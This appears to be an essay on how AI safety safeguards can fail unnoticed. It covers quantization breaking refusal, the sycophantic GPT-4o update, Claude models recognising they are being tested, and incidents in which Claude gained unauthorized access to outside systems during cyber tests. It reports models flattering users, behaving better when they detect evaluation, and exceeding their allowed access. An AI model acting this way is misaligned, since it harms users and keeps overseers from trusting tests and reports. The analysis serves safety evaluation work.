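A disturbance strong enough to break refusal can also destroy a model's general language ability. After Liu, Wu and colleagues rounded both the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, so it could no longer predict ordinary text. No judge can measure the safety of a model in that state, and the three used here disagreed. The HarmBench classifier found no harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 flagged 72% of responses, and a search for refusal phrases counted every response as compliance.

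After disturbing a model's activations or weights, testers need to check that it still writes coherently and performs ordinary tasks. Passing those checks doesn't show that its safety behavior is intact. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), 4-bit rounding lowered Qwen2.5-7B's refusal of harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%, but its score on a medical exam fell by only 1.7%.

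These tests also need harmless requests for comparison. Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied with fewer jailbreaks, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts written in the same style rose by 5.7 points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. The direction of the effect can vary even within one model family. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding raised refusal of safe requests by 22.4 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and lowered it by 15.2 points in the next size up.

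Testing at several doses is better than testing at one because refusal can fail abruptly. In the study of rounded attention data, Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests at full precision and 71.6% at 3 bits, but only 13.4% at 2 bits. Testing only at 4 bits would not have shown where refusal fails, while testing only at 2 bits might have suggested that the model had no margin.

Random knockouts can be a poor control for targeted ones even when both disable the same number of components, because the randomly chosen components may be nearly inactive. It is fairer to match how much the knockouts change the activations or weights, as Kaya did.

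Because one backup can hide the loss of another, testers need to disable components in pairs and measure the refusal margin for each pair.

| How A and B are related | Drop in margin, A out | Drop, B out | Drop, both out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is silent until A fails | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| Both always contribute | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In both cases the model refuses after either knockout and complies after both, so telling the cases apart takes a measurement of the margin as well as refusal counts. If fine-tuning destroyed B, the margin in the second case would fall from 3 to 1, and a noise test would probably detect the loss. In the first case the margin would stay at 3 and small amounts of noise would have the same effect as before, so only knocking out A would reveal the loss.

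## Evidence from deployed systems

Besides relying on the model's own refusals, the developer of a deployed chat service decides what training rewards, runs separate classifiers, monitors use and approves each update. One of these protections can fail while others hide the failure, just as one pathway inside a network can hide the failure of another. Outsiders can rarely disable parts of a deployed system to test it, so the evidence comes from what developers disclose and what a few outside assessors conclude. In each case, what failed could have been a backup, the main safeguard, or only part of a safety margin.

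### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes what the model learns. One "primary reward signal" had been restraining sycophancy. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the primary signal's influence. The user ratings probably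 increased sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose, for example, that training gives an honest answer 2 points more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.8. Any one change leaves a lead of 1.2, so the model still learns to be honest, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.4, so the model learns to flatter. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, but only its tests of the combined model could have revealed such a problem.

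The main safeguard seems to have lost its margin here. OpenAI doesn't describe a second signal that should have taken over when the first weakened, so there is no sign that the update removed a backup. This also wasn't a hidden loss as defined earlier, because the model's ordinary behavior changed, and a clean test for flattery would probably have caught it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training the model with and without each change, which would have shown how much each contributed.

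### Why the tests before release passed

The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The small number of users who were given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it.

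The A/B tests and the training both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If people reward flattery, the same bias teaches a model to flatter and helps it pass the tests. This resembles a common-cause failure, in which one cause damages both a safeguard and the test meant to check it. OpenAI doesn't draw this connection, but says the A/B tests lacked the right signals to show the problem.

The expert testers were a more independent check, and they had doubts about the model. But OpenAI gave more weight to favorable numbers, so the testers' doubts couldn't block the launch by themselves. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good, which will presumably lead to more false alarms.

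### Suppressing a model's sense of being tested

A model can also pass a test because it recognizes that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, said it could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025).

Anthropic investigated this in the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being evaluated, then tested it in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. According to Hua, who has trained models to act differently in tests, they used some directions from a sparse autoencoder's features and others from pairs of prompts that described a scenario as fictional or real. Researchers find refusal directions with a method much like the second.

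*Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that when the features were suppressed, the model said much less often that it suspected a test and, in some cases, misbehaved more often.

This experiment is a knockout test of which pathway produces the good behavior. A model might refrain from blackmail because it has a general restraint against harming people, or because it recognizes that someone is testing it. Either is enough in a test, but only the general restraint can help in real use. Recognizing the test is worse than having no backup, because it makes a missing restraint harder to find without protecting anyone.

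Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share a of tests, testers will measure

misbehavior in tests = (1 − a) × 10%

When the model recognizes 90% of tests (a = 90%), testers measure a rate of 1%, a tenth of the true rate. If they suppress recognition until a is 45%, they measure 5.5%. A straight line through these two results gives 10% at zero recognition, which is the rate in real use. In practice, testers don't know a, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so partial suppression will understate the true rate by an unknown amount.

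The suppression may also remove more than the model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Transformer, one of the representations concerned "fake or suspicious content" and another "rationalism and AI safety." A model may need the first to detect real fraud and the second to assess whether an action is safe. Researchers could test this by suppressing the same features in scenarios that the model already treats as real. If it misbehaves more there too, the features support its safe behavior more generally.

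Transformer also reports that these representations grew stronger during training, which could hide a loss of redundancy. Training could weaken the model's general restraint while making it better at spotting tests, and its test scores would stay the same or even improve. Detecting this would again require a matched comparison of two checkpoints with equal scores, with recognition suppressed to the same degree in each. If suppression increased misbehavior only in the later checkpoint, its good scores would have come to depend on recognizing the test.

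The concern seems to have become more pressing since Anthropic repeated the suppression test on another model. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on behavior. But in the formula above, a would be close to 1 for such a model, so an ordinary test would show almost nothing about how it behaves when it believes the stakes are real. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, had already raised evaluation awareness as a weakness in Anthropic's alignment assessment when it reviewed the company's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

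The Sonnet 5 card also reports that the model resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly easier to mislead with a harmful system prompt or by starting its answer for it. A lost backup could produce this pattern of better scores on most tests and worse scores on those that bypass the main pathway. The evidence is weak because Anthropic calls the regressions minor and the two releases may differ in much more than a single round of fine-tuning.

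### Safeguards that were off without anyone knowing

The clearest losses of redundancy in deployed systems involve safeguards outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

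Anthropic had deliberately left out the cyber safeguards in its released models, as is standard in such tests. Isolation from the internet was therefore the main safeguard, and when it failed, little remained except the model's own restraint. Telling the model that its targets were simulated probably weakened that restraint too. Models can therefore behave worse, as well as better, when they believe they are being tested.

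One of the incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find it until August. The isolation failure was what engineers call latent, because a test could run normally with the connection open.

The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which the model had internet access. Staff came across the missed transcripts while assembling material for METR. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage of the scan flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

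The scan found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only detection rates below 47%, and that assumes that the four are typical and that knowing about them didn't influence the scan's design.

A second case more closely resembles the loss of a backup. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity perspective, says that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The disclosure led to a less favorable retrospective assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

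The chat model's own refusals could have hidden the gap in screening, as they could when a guard model fails. This would be a hidden loss of redundancy in the service as a whole. It could happen without any change to the model's weights, so it isn't evidence about whether fine-tuning causes such losses inside a network. The added risk depends on how many requests went unscreened and how many of those the model would have answered.

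If testers sent harmful requests along the same route as customers' requests each week and checked the classifier's own labels, they would find a complete outage within about a week. Finding a partial gap would take longer unless the test requests covered every model and route.

### Which barrier keeps the risk low

Dung and Mai's warning about multiplying failure rates also applies to developers' arguments that catastrophic risk is low. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Misalignment here means, roughly, that something objectionable in the model's computation influences what it does.

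As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains, the argument divides misalignment into kinds and estimates the risk from each as a product:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The last factor must apply to cases where misalignment exists but nobody has found it. Suppose safeguards would stop 80% of harmful actions by misaligned models in general, but only 20% by models whose misalignment had escaped every test. If there is a 5% chance of such a model, the chance that it exists and its harmful action gets through is 4%, whereas the general figure would give 1%. Mowshowitz makes the same objection without numbers, arguing that undetected misalignment is also unlikely to have been mitigated. He adds that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities. The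 claims therefore support each other less than their number suggests.

METR examined the same argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made a best guess that the risk as of July was indeed low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the report's public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

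METR judges the risk of catastrophe to be low mainly because the models aren't capable of causing one. Two other barriers are that the models wouldn't try and that somebody would stop them if they did. In METR's view, there would still be reason to think the risk low if either the alignment training or the safeguards were missing, but most of that confidence would disappear without the limits on capability.

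Limited capability is an unusual barrier because developers are working to remove it. While it lasts, an absence of catastrophes shows little about the other two barriers, alignment training and safeguards. METR questions whether the evidence establishes that these two would be enough on their own. It does not claim that they have gotten worse, so its judgment is not evidence of a hidden loss.

METR had reasoned similarly about a different risk earlier in the year. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, because later evidence indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this work in key fields. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. One problem with that evidence was that Anthropic had counted a missing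 survey answer as a "no."

### What assessors can see and publish

None of these cases includes a controlled comparison in which assessors disabled the same safeguard before and after a change to the suspected cause alone. The cases can therefore show that a protection was weak or absent, but not that an update removed a working backup.

Assessors often can't make that comparison themselves. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, was based on much greater access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,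 explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that the redactions mattered, but readers can't check the redacted evidence behind its conclusions.

Developers can report only the failures they find, so a developer that searches 481 million transcripts may appear to have a worse record than one that searches none. The number of published incidents is therefore a poor guide to which company has lost more safeguards.

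Developers could disclose more about redundancy without revealing how their models work. Before and after every major update, they could disable each safeguard in turn on a private copy of the service and publish how often the service complied with harmful requests each time. An outside assessor with access to the copy could confirm that the safeguard was off and that every test used the same requests.
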